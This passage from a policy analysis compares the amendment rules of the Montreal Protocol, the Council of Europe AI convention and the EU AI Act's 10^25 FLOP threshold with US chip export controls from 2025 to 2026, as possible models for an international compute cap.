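A developing country's later cuts would start from its average CFC use in 1995 to 1997, or from 0.3 kilograms a head if that was lower. This gave governments some reason to use more CFCs in those years, though the ceiling limited how much they could gain. A scheduled review of chip shares could similarly reward states for building data centres beforehand.

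The protocol also made an exception for factories already under construction, which suited the Soviet Union. A country could add their output to its 1986 production if it finished them by the end of 1990 and its annual consumption did not exceed 0.5 kilograms per person. Negotiators setting a compute cap would probably face similar requests about half-built data centres.

Every country's CFC limit eventually reached zero, but developing countries had more time to get there. Under the 1990 schedule, their deadline was 2010, ten years after the richer countries'. The 1992 adjustment moved the richer countries' deadline from 2000 to 1996 and left 2010 in place for developing countries, which widened the gap to 14 years.

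The London amendment also created the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay the agreed extra costs of compliance, such as converting factories. The amendment states that developing countries' ability to comply will depend on that money and on access to technology. A developing country that cannot meet its limits because the help is inadequate can notify the other parties, who may not begin non-compliance proceedings against it until they have met to discuss the problem. This gives developing countries more leverage over promised help than the non-nuclear states have under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and they can use it without ending the treaty.

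The fund still depends on what donors will pay. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) reports that the fund received a record $965 million for 2024 to 2026. The protocol's technical panel estimated that the fund would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for the next three years, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). In November 2026 governments agreed on $695 million, including $335 million left over from earlier funding (allAfrica's *Rwanda*). The total is little more than half of the panel's lowest estimate.

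### The Kigali Amendment

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) became common substitutes for CFCs because they don't damage the ozone layer, but many are powerful greenhouse gases. Since the protocol did not list HFCs, the parties had to use the slower amendment procedure to limit them. Micronesia and Mauritius proposed an amendment in 2009, according to The Indian Express' *The Kigali Amendment at 10* (2026). Governments adopted it in Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2016, and it took effect in January 2019, almost ten years after it was proposed.

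Most richer countries had to cut HFC consumption by 10 per cent from 2019 and 40 per cent from 2024, and must cut it by 85 per cent by 2036. India will freeze its consumption in 2028, make its first cut of 10 per cent in 2032 and reach a cut of 85 per cent in 2047.

A final cut of 85 per cent leaves some of the inequality that a ban would remove. If one country uses twice as much HFC per head as another and both cut their use by 85 per cent, the first still uses twice as much per head.

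By November 2026, 176 of the protocol's 198 parties had ratified the amendment. The other 22 included Iran, Iraq, Algeria and Ukraine. Almost all parties have met their first targets, and world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). KT Press also reports an unexplained gap between the HFC-23 emissions that countries report and those that scientists infer from the atmosphere.

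### How environmental treaties allow amendments

Few treaties let a majority impose a significant new obligation on a dissenting state. *Treaty amendment procedures* (Bélanger and Morin, 2023, *Leiden Journal of International Law*) surveyed 691 environmental agreements signed from 1857 to 2015, each between at least three states. Of these, 335 had provisions on amendment. Those 335 contained 491 separate procedures, because many treaties have different rules for their main text and their annexes.

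They classified each procedure by who must agree to adopt an amendment, who must accept it before it takes effect, and whom it then binds. Of 124 possible combinations of rules, they found 52 in use, which they grouped into four types:

| Type | What one unwilling state can do | Share of procedures | Average amendments per treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Veto | Stop the amendment for everyone | 33.8% | 0.87 |
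| Soft Veto | Stop its adoption, or let others go ahead without it | 20.4% | 0.62 |
| Soft Majority | Keep only itself out | 39.3% | 2.75 |
| Hard Majority | Accept the amendment or leave the treaty | 6.1% | 1.40 |

Montreal's amendments follow the Soft Majority pattern. Its adjustments would belong to Hard Majority, the rarest group, and to an even rarer subset of it, because a state that votes against an adjustment is bound unless it leaves. Bélanger and Morin found only 16 amendment procedures that could bind a state in this way, and most cover minor matters or states with little at stake. Under the 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests, for instance, a majority can bind other parties to an amendment, but the United States, Russia and Britain each have a veto.

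Treaties without an amendment procedure averaged only 0.10 amendments. This doesn't prove that better procedures cause more amendments, because negotiators probably put more effort into the procedure when they expect to need it. The share of new treaties with amendment provisions rose from about a third in the decades before 1970 to almost 70 per cent by the early 2000s. But the mix of types has hardly changed, so newer treaties are no more likely to let a majority decide.

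Power also seems to affect how treaties handle amendments. Bélanger and Morin measured inequality within a treaty as the richest party's share of the members' combined GDP minus the share it would have if all were equal. More unequal treaties were less likely to have an amendment procedure. When they did have one, it was more likely to be a Hard Veto, as it was in treaties that included the United States or Russia. China's treaties tended to use Soft Majority, partly because China had joined fewer small agreements. These are correlations, but they fit the idea that a powerful state would rather negotiate again than risk being outvoted.

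Bélanger and Morin also warn that allowing states to opt out splits a treaty into different sets of obligations. The Stockholm Convention of 2001, which restricts toxic chemicals that persist in the environment, had added 20 substances to its original 12. Australia had accepted none of the additions, India eight and China 11.

Counting opt-outs understates the split, because the old terms also govern relations between each state that opts out and every state that doesn't. A treaty with six members has 15 pairs of states, and a single opt-out leaves five of those pairs, or a third, under the old text. The 22 parties outside the Kigali Amendment are 11 per cent of the membership, but they leave about 21 per cent of the pairs under the earlier terms.

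### Whether the method would work for a compute cap

An AI treaty could follow the Montreal Protocol by letting the parties change numerical limits, such as a FLOP threshold, by adjustment, but requiring an amendment to regulate something new, such as the running of existing models. The European Commission can similarly change the EU's threshold without a new law. But a new subject might need urgent regulation. HFCs spread for decades before Montreal's parties limited them, and the parties to an AI treaty could not wait that long if developers found a dangerous way around a limit on training.

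The Montreal Protocol also measures different chemicals on a common scale. The parties multiply the quantity of each ozone-depleting chemical by its ozone-depleting potential, a measure of the damage it does per tonne, and can adjust the potentials by vote. An AI treaty could similarly multiply the FLOP in a training run by a factor for algorithmic efficiency. This factor would be harder to set. Scientists can estimate what a tonne of a chemical will do, but Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can confidently predict what an AI model will be able to do before training it. Developers would also have a strong interest in arguing for a low factor.

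The ozone timetable is also much too slow for AI. An adjustment takes about a year, since governments must receive the proposal six months before the meeting and the result normally takes effect six months after notice. A tonne of CFCs does the same damage throughout that delay, but a training run at the old cap becomes more effective as algorithms improve. At the threefold yearly improvement that MIRI assumes, the run would become three times as effective during that year and 81 times as effective over the four years between assessments.

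A harder problem is that the ozone parties mostly wanted to move in the same direction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes Montreal's success to scientific consensus about the danger, alternative technologies, and economic arrangements that made cooperation attractive to developing countries. Refrigerators could work without CFCs, and DuPont could sell the replacement chemicals. Smaller, specialised AI models could replace some uses of frontier models, but a company or army that wants the most capable system would not regard them as equivalent. Governments would therefore face steady pressure to loosen the cap, which they could do by the same voting procedure used to tighten it.

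One remedy is to let a majority lower the cap but require consensus to raise it. This would help protect against raising the cap too hastily, but a mistaken cut would be hard to reverse, and the states with the largest AI industries would be the least likely to accept the rule. They might accept a narrower rule that let a majority lower the cap by no more than the estimated improvement in algorithms. Those estimates vary widely, so the treaty would also need to limit how much the cap could fall each year.

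Montreal's two majorities would not solve the problem of the great powers either. An AI treaty could require a majority of the states with frontier developers and a majority of the others. If the first group contained only the United States and China, a majority would require both, so each would have a veto, as in MIRI's November draft. If a third state joined the group, it and China could outvote the United States, which might then refuse to join the treaty.

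A state that loses a vote can also leave the Montreal Protocol on a year's notice, once it has been bound for four years. *Trump moves to pull US out of bedrock global climate treaty* (Freedman, Nilsen and Waldenberg, 2026) reported that in January 2026 the United States moved to leave the UN climate convention, which does not even require it to cut emissions. The United States has remained in the ozone treaty, where compliance is cheap and leaving would bring trade restrictions. A binding vote on compute would be more dependable if leaving hurt a state more than obeying, but other states would find the United States and China the hardest to punish.

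Converging on equal terms would also be harder for AI. Negotiators of the ozone treaty could aim for zero CFCs, which put every country in the same position. Few proposals would ban all AI training, so negotiators would have to decide whether equality meant the same cap per model, the same number of chips per country or the same number per person. An equal number per person would give India about four times as many chips as the United States because of its larger population. The ozone parties could also let poorer countries catch up without fearing them, because more refrigerators in India did not threaten other countries' security. American officials would probably see a scheduled rise in China's share of the world's chips as a security threat.

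## American chip export rules and the sharing out of computing power by country

No treaty allots computing power to states, but in January 2025 the United States issued its own rule for doing so. The AI Diffusion Rule set a numerical limit on the computing power most countries could import. The United States could attempt this because American companies design most of the world's AI chips, and US export law also covers chips that foreign factories make with American technology. The government never enforced the rule, so its effects are unknown, but it still shows how one state chose to divide computing power and, through the reaction to it, what others thought of their shares.

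With the rule, the Biden administration wanted the world's AI to run "on American rails", according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It also wanted to keep advanced AI away from China. The treaty drafts by MIRI and Finke are instead meant to limit AI development everywhere.

### Three groups of countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that controls exports, released its *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) a week before President Joe Biden left office. The rule measures chips by total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100 has a TPP of about 15,800.

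| Group | Members | Limit on advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Top | The United States and 18 allies and partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | None |
| Middle | Most other countries, including India, Israel, Poland and Brazil | 790 million TPP per country for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s |
| Bottom | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and others under American arms embargoes | Officials would normally refuse a licence |

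Each country in the middle group had one limit for the whole period rather than a yearly quota. Once a country reached its limit, BIS would refuse further licences. Each year, BIS and three other American departments would review the limits for later years, but the capped countries had no part in the review.

The rules let every country in the middle group buy the same number of chips, so Luxembourg could buy as many as India, which has about 2,000 times as many people.

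The national cap was looser than it looked, because each buyer could import about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, and these chips did not count towards the cap. Thirty universities importing that many each would bring in 51,000 chips a year, more than the cap allowed in three years.

### How a capped country could get more

A government could double its country's cap by signing an arrangement with the United States. According to the White House, the government would have to align its policies on export controls, clean energy and technology security with American ones.

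Companies could also apply for approved status. A company from the middle group could start with about 40,000 H100s in one country in early 2025 and build up to about 320,000 in 2027, more than six times the national cap. These chips did not count towards the cap. In return, the company had to meet American security standards, stop depending on advanced Chinese chips and networking equipment, follow American rules on investing in China and give BIS a list of its customers.

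Companies from the top group could get a broader approval to build data centres in most of the world. But they could put no more than 25 per cent of their AI computing power outside the top group, and no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

The national caps were fixed numbers of chips, but these placement limits were percentages of a company's total stock. An American company with two million chips could install 140,000 of them in India, nearly three times India's own cap of 50,000. If the company doubled its stock, it could also double the number it installed in India, with at least half of its chips still in the United States. Indian companies without approval would still have to share the 50,000. For a capped country, the easiest way to get much more compute would often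 have been to host a foreign company's data centre.

### Objections and withdrawal

The rule put 17 of the EU's 27 members in the middle group. Members of the European Parliament complained in *US export controls of AI chips* (2025) that this divided the single market, and the foreign ministers of the three Baltic states objected on the same ground. The European Commission's *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* called the EU an economic opportunity for the United States, "not a security risk". The Polish institute PISM (2025) found the official criteria for the top group unclear and questioned the omission of Israel and Switzerland.

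Some of these countries were far below the cap. Brussels Signal's *Not such close allies* (2025) cites Polish government sources who said that Poland used less than 10 per cent of its new limit. Poland objected anyway, partly because it was a US ally and had been ranked below Spain. Euronews (2025) quoted a critic who was worried about growth, and who accepted that Portugal would not be buying big data centres yet but thought it might be in five years.

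The capped countries had no procedure for moving up to the top group. Only the American government could promote them, and it could decide what to demand in return. *Trump should support European AI allies*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, urged the new president to promote Poland and the Baltic states and to use the decision to steer allied defence spending.

Foreigners could send comments to BIS. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2025) did so on 12 May 2025, three days before the rule's main requirements were due to apply. The next day, the Trump administration dropped the rule and told officials not to enforce it (BIS, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025).

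BIS said it was removing the rule mainly because the rule burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries it had reduced to "second-tier status". The capped countries got what they wanted, but CEPA notes that some American companies and members of Congress had also asked for the rule's removal, so it is hard to tell how much the foreign complaints alone would have achieved.

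The withdrawal also showed that promises made under such a rule were unreliable. The White House had offered approved companies from the top group "global and enduring" status, but it abandoned the scheme four months later.

### A fixed ceiling and a sliding scale

In China's case, the dispute was over the quality of chips that American companies could sell there. *Back to the Future*, an analysis by the American research firm Rhodium Group, distinguishes two approaches. A "freeze-in-place" policy holds China at a fixed level of technology while the United States moves ahead. Under a "sliding scale", the permitted level rises over time but stays behind the best American chips. The United States had long used a sliding scale, but in September 2022 Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, argued that a lead of a couple of generations was no longer enough and that the country needed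 as large a lead as possible. The first broad controls on AI chips followed in October.

Suppose the best American chip has a performance of 100, which doubles every year, and export rules at first let China buy chips with a performance of 25.

| Year | Best American chip | Chip allowed under a fixed ceiling | America's advantage | Chip allowed at a quarter of the best | America's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
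| 0 | 100 | 25 | 4 times | 25 | 4 times |
| 1 | 200 | 25 | 8 times | 50 | 4 times |
| 2 | 400 | 25 | 16 times | 100 | 4 times |
| 3 | 800 | 25 | 32 times | 200 | 4 times |
| 4 | 1,600 | 25 | 64 times | 400 | 4 times |

The chips China can buy go from two years behind to six years behind under the fixed ceiling, but stay two years behind under the sliding one. The sliding ceiling also keeps the performance ratio constant, although the absolute difference in performance still grows from 75 to 1,200.

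The effect of either policy also depends on what China can make for itself. If China's best chip starts at 10 and doubles every 18 months, it passes the fixed ceiling after about two years. The ceiling then no longer limits the quality of China's chips, but it may still limit their number. Rhodium Group reports estimates of between 200,000 and more than 700,000 AI chips in 2025 from Huawei, China's main AI chip designer. Nvidia had shipped more than 3.6 million of its newest type by mid-2025.

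The Trump administration's reasoning implied a different sliding scale, tied to Chinese chips instead of American ones. As Huawei improved, Nvidia could sell China better chips, so Huawei would not have the market to itself. Rhodium Group objects that this gives China another reason to support its own chipmakers, because each advance at home also forces the United States to relax its controls. In the example, raising the best Chinese chip from 25 to 50 would let China buy American chips at 50 as well. Treaty reviews that follow bargaining power likewise reward countries for strengthening their own position.

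The Diffusion Rule contained a threshold that adjusted automatically, though it applied to AI models and not to chips. The rule restricted exports of the weights (the numbers that training produces and that make a model work) of powerful private models. It exempted any model trained with less compute than it would take to match the best published model, so each better open model would have raised the threshold. This made sense because restricting a model achieves little when everyone can download an equivalent. It also meant that a Chinese company could have loosened an American export control by publishing a good enough model.

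### From the H20 to the H200

Nvidia introduced the H20 chip in late 2023 to comply with American export limits. It had too little raw computing power to be much use for training large models, but its memory made it good at running them. On 9 April 2025, during a trade war, the US government restricted its sale to China. By mid-July the government had assured Nvidia that it would grant licences.

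Officials gave several explanations for the reversal. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said he wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. He also suggested that the United States had traded the chips for access to Chinese rare earth magnets, though the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had told the Senate there would be no such exchange. The policy was a sliding scale if the first explanation was right, but if the second was right, the ceiling depended on what Washington needed from Beijing at the time.

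The next step was much larger. Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities* (2026) describes a rule that took effect on 15 January 2026. Under it, officials would consider sales of chips such as the H200 to China case by case instead of normally refusing them. By the American government's measure, the H200 has six to seven times the processing performance of the H20. Sellers had to certify that American customers had enough supply, and an independent American laboratory had to test the chips. *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026), by the AI hardware installer Introl, also reports a 25 per cent tariff and a 50 per cent limit on volume.

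According to the Compute Law Blog (2026), eligible chips must have a TPP below 21,000. The government had therefore raised the ceiling and then fixed it again. Unless officials keep raising it, the chips that China may buy will fall further behind with each new generation of American chips, as in the left half of the table.

### Chips for rent

Chinese companies that could not buy American AI chips could often rent time on them in other countries. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of these chips as the controls on China tightened. In October 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that rented overseas capacity would supply about 24 per cent of China's compute by the end of the year, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to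 AI chips*. About three quarters of that capacity was in South-East Asia.

The hasty end of the Diffusion Rule opened another gap. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that the decision not to enforce the rule left room for sales to Chinese companies' operations outside China. BIS (2026) explained in guidance dated 31 May 2026 that such sales still needed a licence, because that requirement predated the rule. The gap had lasted about a year by then, and it was unclear how many chips had been sold this way.

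BIS addressed the renting of computing power in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, described in the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule requires suppliers to get a licence to provide chips to any data centre, anywhere, that gives companies from China or other embargoed countries access to more than 12 million TPP, roughly 750 H100s. Data centres that already give such access have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, 18 months after the government had stopped defending it.

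The new rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and BIS can add other countries. It sets no national caps. Officials decide each case partly on how well the country controls exports and cooperates with BIS. This may be worse for a Malaysian company than the old cap, under which officials would normally approve sales up to a published number that the company could plan around. Chips going to American-headquartered companies' own operations in these five countries are exempt from this requirement but must be reported monthly.

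Governments that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions and further licence requirements, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Malaysia, which has attracted nearly $100 billion of investment as a data centre hub since 2021, told its data centres to comply within two days of the rule's release (CNA, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026).

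American law may be a greater obstacle. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity as a service. BIS had also supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests it doubted it already had that power. The rule is open for comment until 19 January 2027, so its terms may change again.

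### Anthropic's case for locking in a lead

The AI company Anthropic makes the most explicit argument for using chip controls to secure a lasting advantage. Its paper *2028*, published in May 2026, urges the United States and its allies to "lock in a 12-24 month lead" over China. It calls for tighter controls on chips and chip-making equipment, an end to remote access, and action against distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a rival's.

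Anthropic expects Huawei to produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. It argues that a lead in chips should grow into a wider lead in AI, because more computing power allows more experiments, which lead to better algorithms, and because AI models increasingly help to build their successors. Anthropic thinks the Chinese government would use such a lead for repression at home and military advantage abroad. It also argues that a close race would push companies to release models without enough testing and make governments reluctant to regulate. In its view, a large American lead would leave time to work on safety and put the United States in a better position to negotiate with China about safety.

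In the doubling example, a lead of 12 to 24 months would leave China with between a quarter and a half of the best available performance. But in Anthropic's preferred scenario for 2028, the lead is still growing, so the policy would work more like the fixed ceiling. Anthropic favours this outcome and describes how the advantage would entrench itself: "the lead strengthens the coalition, the coalition strengthens the lead".

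The safety argument is worth taking seriously, because a developer whose rival is two years behind has more time to be careful than one whose rival is three months behind. However, several American companies would still be racing one another. Anthropic also competes with the Chinese developers whose access it wants to restrict, which is a reason to check its claims about them but doesn't make those claims wrong.

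The claim about negotiation is weaker. A large lead gives the United States more to offer, including access to chips, but less reason to accept limits on itself. If China expects the gap to keep widening, it may doubt, as Europe might under Forethought's plan, that the United States will keep any promise to share power later. China would then have a reason to use its control of rare earths while it still could.

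### The monopoly argument and Pax Silica

China's government "firmly opposes" the January 2025 restrictions, according to a China Daily headline (2025). Six months later, Premier Li Qiang told an AI conference in Shanghai that AI risked becoming an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. This argument also appeals to developing countries. In 2024 more than 140 states co-sponsored a Chinese-drafted UN resolution that called for helping poorer countries build AI capacity and for a non-discriminatory business environment.

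The American rules give this argument some support. Under the Diffusion Rule, an American company could have installed far more chips in India than Indian buyers could get under the national cap. Under the 2026 rule, an American company can send chips to its own data centre in Malaysia without the licence that a Malaysian competitor needs. Both rules have a security reason, since American officials can supervise American companies more easily, but they still give those companies a commercial advantage.

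The argument is less convincing as an explanation of why most poor countries have so little compute. Few of them would have come near a limit of 50,000 chips, because they lack the money and electricity. China also restricts exports when doing so serves its interests, as its controls on rare earths show, so a Chinese monopoly would be little improvement for Brazil.

The United States has also tried to build support by inviting countries into Pax Silica, a coalition the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals and chips to data centres. Japan, South Korea, Britain, Australia, Israel and Singapore were among the first to sign its declaration, and India joined in February 2026. The declaration is a political statement, not a binding treaty, and it doesn't guarantee any country a share of chips. In November, Singapore, which had signed the declaration,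 became one of the five countries subject to the new licence requirement.

Other countries depend on the United States for AI models as well as chips. In June 2026 the Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its most powerful models, which cut off users in Europe and elsewhere (China Daily, 2026). Virkkunen replied that Europe was an economic opportunity and not a security risk, almost exactly what she had said about chips 17 months earlier.

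### Quick changes without a vote

The United States changed its chip export rules seven times in the 22 months between January 2025 and November 2026. It issued the Diffusion Rule, blocked exports of the H20 chip, dropped the Diffusion Rule, allowed H20 exports again, opened sales of the H200, closed the gap in the rules for Chinese companies abroad, and restricted remote access to chips. By comparison, the parties to the Montreal Protocol took almost ten years to agree on limits for HFCs and bring them into force.

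The ability to change export rules quickly is useful because AI develops fast. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) cites a requirement in American law that export controls have "the flexibility to be adapted". Officials could correct a bad rule before it took effect and respond to a new form of evasion without waiting for dozens of countries to ratify the change. But data centres take years to plan, and most licences for advanced chips under the framework would have lasted only one year. A government that built its AI policy around an American allowance would have had to rebuild it several times.

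The United States could act quickly because it needed nobody else's consent. Poland could complain and DIGITALEUROPE could submit comments, but neither could block a change or put one to a vote. They could not withdraw either, since they had never joined an agreement, and the closest equivalent was to buy from someone else. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, warned that capped countries might gradually move away from American technology and turn to open models, which the controls did not cover. That threat is still fairly weak because nobody else can supply enough advanced chips, but it will become stronger if Huawei can.

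A treaty that allotted chips would have to give countries such as Poland and India some say, which would make it slower to revise. Negotiators could avoid some of the delay by agreeing in advance on a formula for adjusting the limit, like the one the Diffusion Rule used for model weights. The limit would then change without a new vote each time, and the countries subject to it would at least have voted on the formula.

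## The Council of Europe convention and the EU's computing threshold

Poland had no vote on the American chip limits, but it has some say over how two other sets of AI rules change. The first is a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which the Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened for signature on 5 September 2024. Every party must consent to any amendment. The second is the EU's AI Act, a law that applies in all 27 EU countries and to foreign companies that offer AI models there. Its main threshold for powerful models can change without any government voting for it.

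### What the convention requires

Each party to the convention must have measures to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The duties cover privacy, equality, transparency and accountability. People whose rights an AI system significantly affects must be able to contest its decisions and complain to an authority. Parties must also assess risks and consider whether to ban particular uses. They must report on what they have done within two years of joining.

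These duties apply to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, a party can either apply the same duties or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second. A party can switch at any time by sending a new declaration. The EU declared that it would meet this obligation through the AI Act, so amending that law would also change how the EU carries out the convention. The other parties would have no vote on the amendment, but the EU would still have to respect the convention's purpose.

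The convention excludes national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect national security. It also exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A compute cap would mainly restrict training before release, which the convention largely does not cover.

### Who has joined

The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed the EU and 20 states as signatories in October 2026, including the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and Israel. Only the EU had ratified the convention, on 15 May 2026. The convention takes effect at least three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members. It is therefore not in force in December 2026, and could not take effect before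 April 2027 even if four more signatories ratified it this month.

The EU's ratification doesn't count towards the three required from Council of Europe members, because the EU is not a member. All 27 EU countries are members, but according to the EU proposal reproduced by EU Monitor, only the Union should become a party. The three ratifications would then have to come from the other 19 members, of which 15 have signed.

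China did not help to draft the convention, so it cannot simply sign it. Once the convention is in force, China would need an invitation from the Committee of Ministers, which represents the Council of Europe's member governments, and every existing party would have to agree. This veto is probably the most valuable privilege that early members get.

### How an amendment would pass

Article 28 sets out the procedure:

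1. Any party, the Committee of Ministers or the Conference of the Parties may propose an amendment.
2. The Council of Europe's Secretary General sends the proposal to the parties.
3. If a party or the Committee made the proposal, the Conference gives the Committee its opinion.
4. The Committee considers the proposal and may approve it.
5. The approved text goes to the parties for acceptance.
6. The amendment takes effect on the 30th day after every party has accepted it.

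The fourth and sixth steps give power to different states. Turkey has not signed the convention but has a vote in the Committee of Ministers because it belongs to the Council of Europe. Japan has no vote there, but if it ratified the convention it could block any amendment by never replying.

The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) justifies the unanimity rule as giving all parties an equal part in the decision and keeping the convention uniform. The rule is stricter than the Vienna Convention's default, because if 20 parties wanted to add a duty and one refused, the text would stay the same for all 21.

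The same document describes the procedure as mainly for minor procedural and technical changes, and suggests amending protocols for major ones. Small changes therefore need unanimity, while negotiators would set the rule for large changes in each protocol. The preamble also allows for further instruments on specific issues. States could use one to add a compute cap for those willing to accept it, as the Montreal Protocol added limits on CFCs.

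The unanimity rule does little harm at present because the convention contains almost no allocations that it could freeze. It has no compute limits, chip quotas or privileged class of states. Countries have the same general duties however many AI chips they have, so keeping the text unchanged doesn't help any of them stay ahead. The Council of Europe calls the convention "essentially technology-neutral" and presents this as a way to make it last. Governments can also update their own measures as AI changes, since the convention mostly lets them decide what is appropriate. The same amendment rule would do much more harm in a treaty with a FLOP limit that needed changing every year.

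A party that disliked the convention could also leave with little more than three months' notice.

### A threshold that triggers duties

The AI Act does set a numerical threshold. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which classifies it as a model with systemic risk. Assuming the same chip speed as in MIRI's case, a company with 4,000 H100s could reach that level in about a month. The threshold is ten times MIRI's proposed cap, but a developer may exceed it by accepting extra duties.

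Those duties include evaluating the model, organising attempts to find its weaknesses, reducing the risks, reporting serious incidents, and protecting the model and its hardware from cyberattacks. Publishing a model under an open licence does not remove these duties, as the news site Arab48 explains. The rules began to apply on 2 August 2025, with extra time for models already on the market. The Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to impose fines a year after that date.

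A developer has two weeks to notify the Commission after passing the threshold or learning that it has. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the developer can then argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it judges the model to be equally capable or influential. The burden of proof therefore shifts from the Commission to the developer once a model passes 10^25.

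### Changing the threshold by delegated act

The AI Act lets the Commission change the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, a binding rule that changes or supplements the less essential parts of an EU law. Under Article 97, the Commission consults experts from the member states, adopts the act and notifies the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments vote. The change takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, a period that either can extend by another three.

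An objection in Parliament needs a majority of all its members, or 361 of 720. In the Council it needs a qualified majority, a large share of the governments representing most of the EU's population. Poland can argue against a change but can't stop it alone. Parliament or the Council can also take the power away from the Commission.

| | Council of Europe convention | EU threshold |
|---|---|---|
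| Who can start a change | Any party, the Committee of Ministers or the Conference of the Parties | The Commission |
| Who can stop it | The Committee, or any one party | A majority in Parliament, or a qualified majority of governments |
| What happens if a government never replies | The amendment fails to take effect | The change goes ahead |
| Time from final text to effect | No limit | About three to six months |

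The Commission cannot use this power to rewrite the duties, which would take a new law. The EU passed one such law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, in 2026, but it did not change the 10^25 threshold. Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission* dates the proposal to 19 November 2025, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the law took effect on 27 July 2026, about eight months later.

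The omnibus also shows that governments are wary of delegating power. It postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to fixed dates. MLex's *EU countries edge toward fixed AI Act legal deadlines* reports that governments replaced the Commission's ability to trigger the start of those rules with fixed dates.

### Why the threshold is still 10^25

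France asked the Commission in January 2025 to update the threshold by August of that year, according to *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025). That July, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission would brief governments in September on plans for an update. The Commission had still not committed to an update by April 2026, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). Its online text still gave the threshold as 10^25 in late November 2026.

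In May 2026 the European Commission completed its formal review, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, which deals with banned practices and the list of high-risk systems. The scientific panel that advises on powerful models met on 23 November to plan its first work, on subjects such as cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. The Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* mentions no review of the threshold.

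The threshold had not changed 22 months after France's request, although the procedure for changing it can take three months. The AI Act obliges the Commission to update the threshold "when necessary", but the Commission decides whether an update is necessary. Parliament and the Council can reject a delegated act but can't write one. If the Commission does nothing, the threshold stays where it is, just as it would under a veto.

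The Act does not make clear whether its computing threshold should rise or fall over time. It mentions better algorithms as a reason for an update, and requires the threshold to "reflect the state of the art". Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold if the aim is to catch every model above a fixed level of capability, but if the aim is to catch only the models closest to the frontier, it should rise as training runs grow. If algorithms improved threefold a year and the largest runs grew fourfold, then after three years the first aim would put the threshold at about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP and the second at 6.4 × 10^26, more than 1,700 times higher.

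### Who would gain from a higher number

Counts of the models above 10^25 differ widely. Tech Jack Solutions' *12 AI Models Now Exceed the EU AI Act's Systemic Risk Threshold* (2026) attributes an April 2026 count of 12 to Epoch AI. A month later, Tech Jack Solutions' *Models Above EU AI Act Systemic Risk Threshold Have More Than Doubled* (2026) put the count at more than 30, also using Epoch's data. Developers are unlikely to have released more than 18 such models in a month, so the two figures probably count different things. The higher figure is closer to the roughly 30 models that MIRI's researchers counted by 2025, and even that is probably too low by now. In April, Bertuzzi reported that tens of models would pass the threshold in the coming months.

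If the threshold stays the same, it will cover more developers as training runs grow. France and Germany want a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, and industry lobbyists have asked for 10^26 FLOP. That would exempt a company with a model of 3 × 10^25 FLOP from the presumption, but not one with a model of 3 × 10^26. The change would therefore most benefit companies somewhat behind the frontier, including most European developers.

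The largest American developers have less to gain from a higher threshold, since their newest models would probably remain above 10^26. They might even prefer the present threshold, because it imposes similar costs on smaller competitors. People who want outside scrutiny of AI also have a reason to keep it, because a model several times smaller than the largest can still be dangerous. A developer of very efficient models just below 10^25 also benefits from the present threshold, since a lower one would cover its models.

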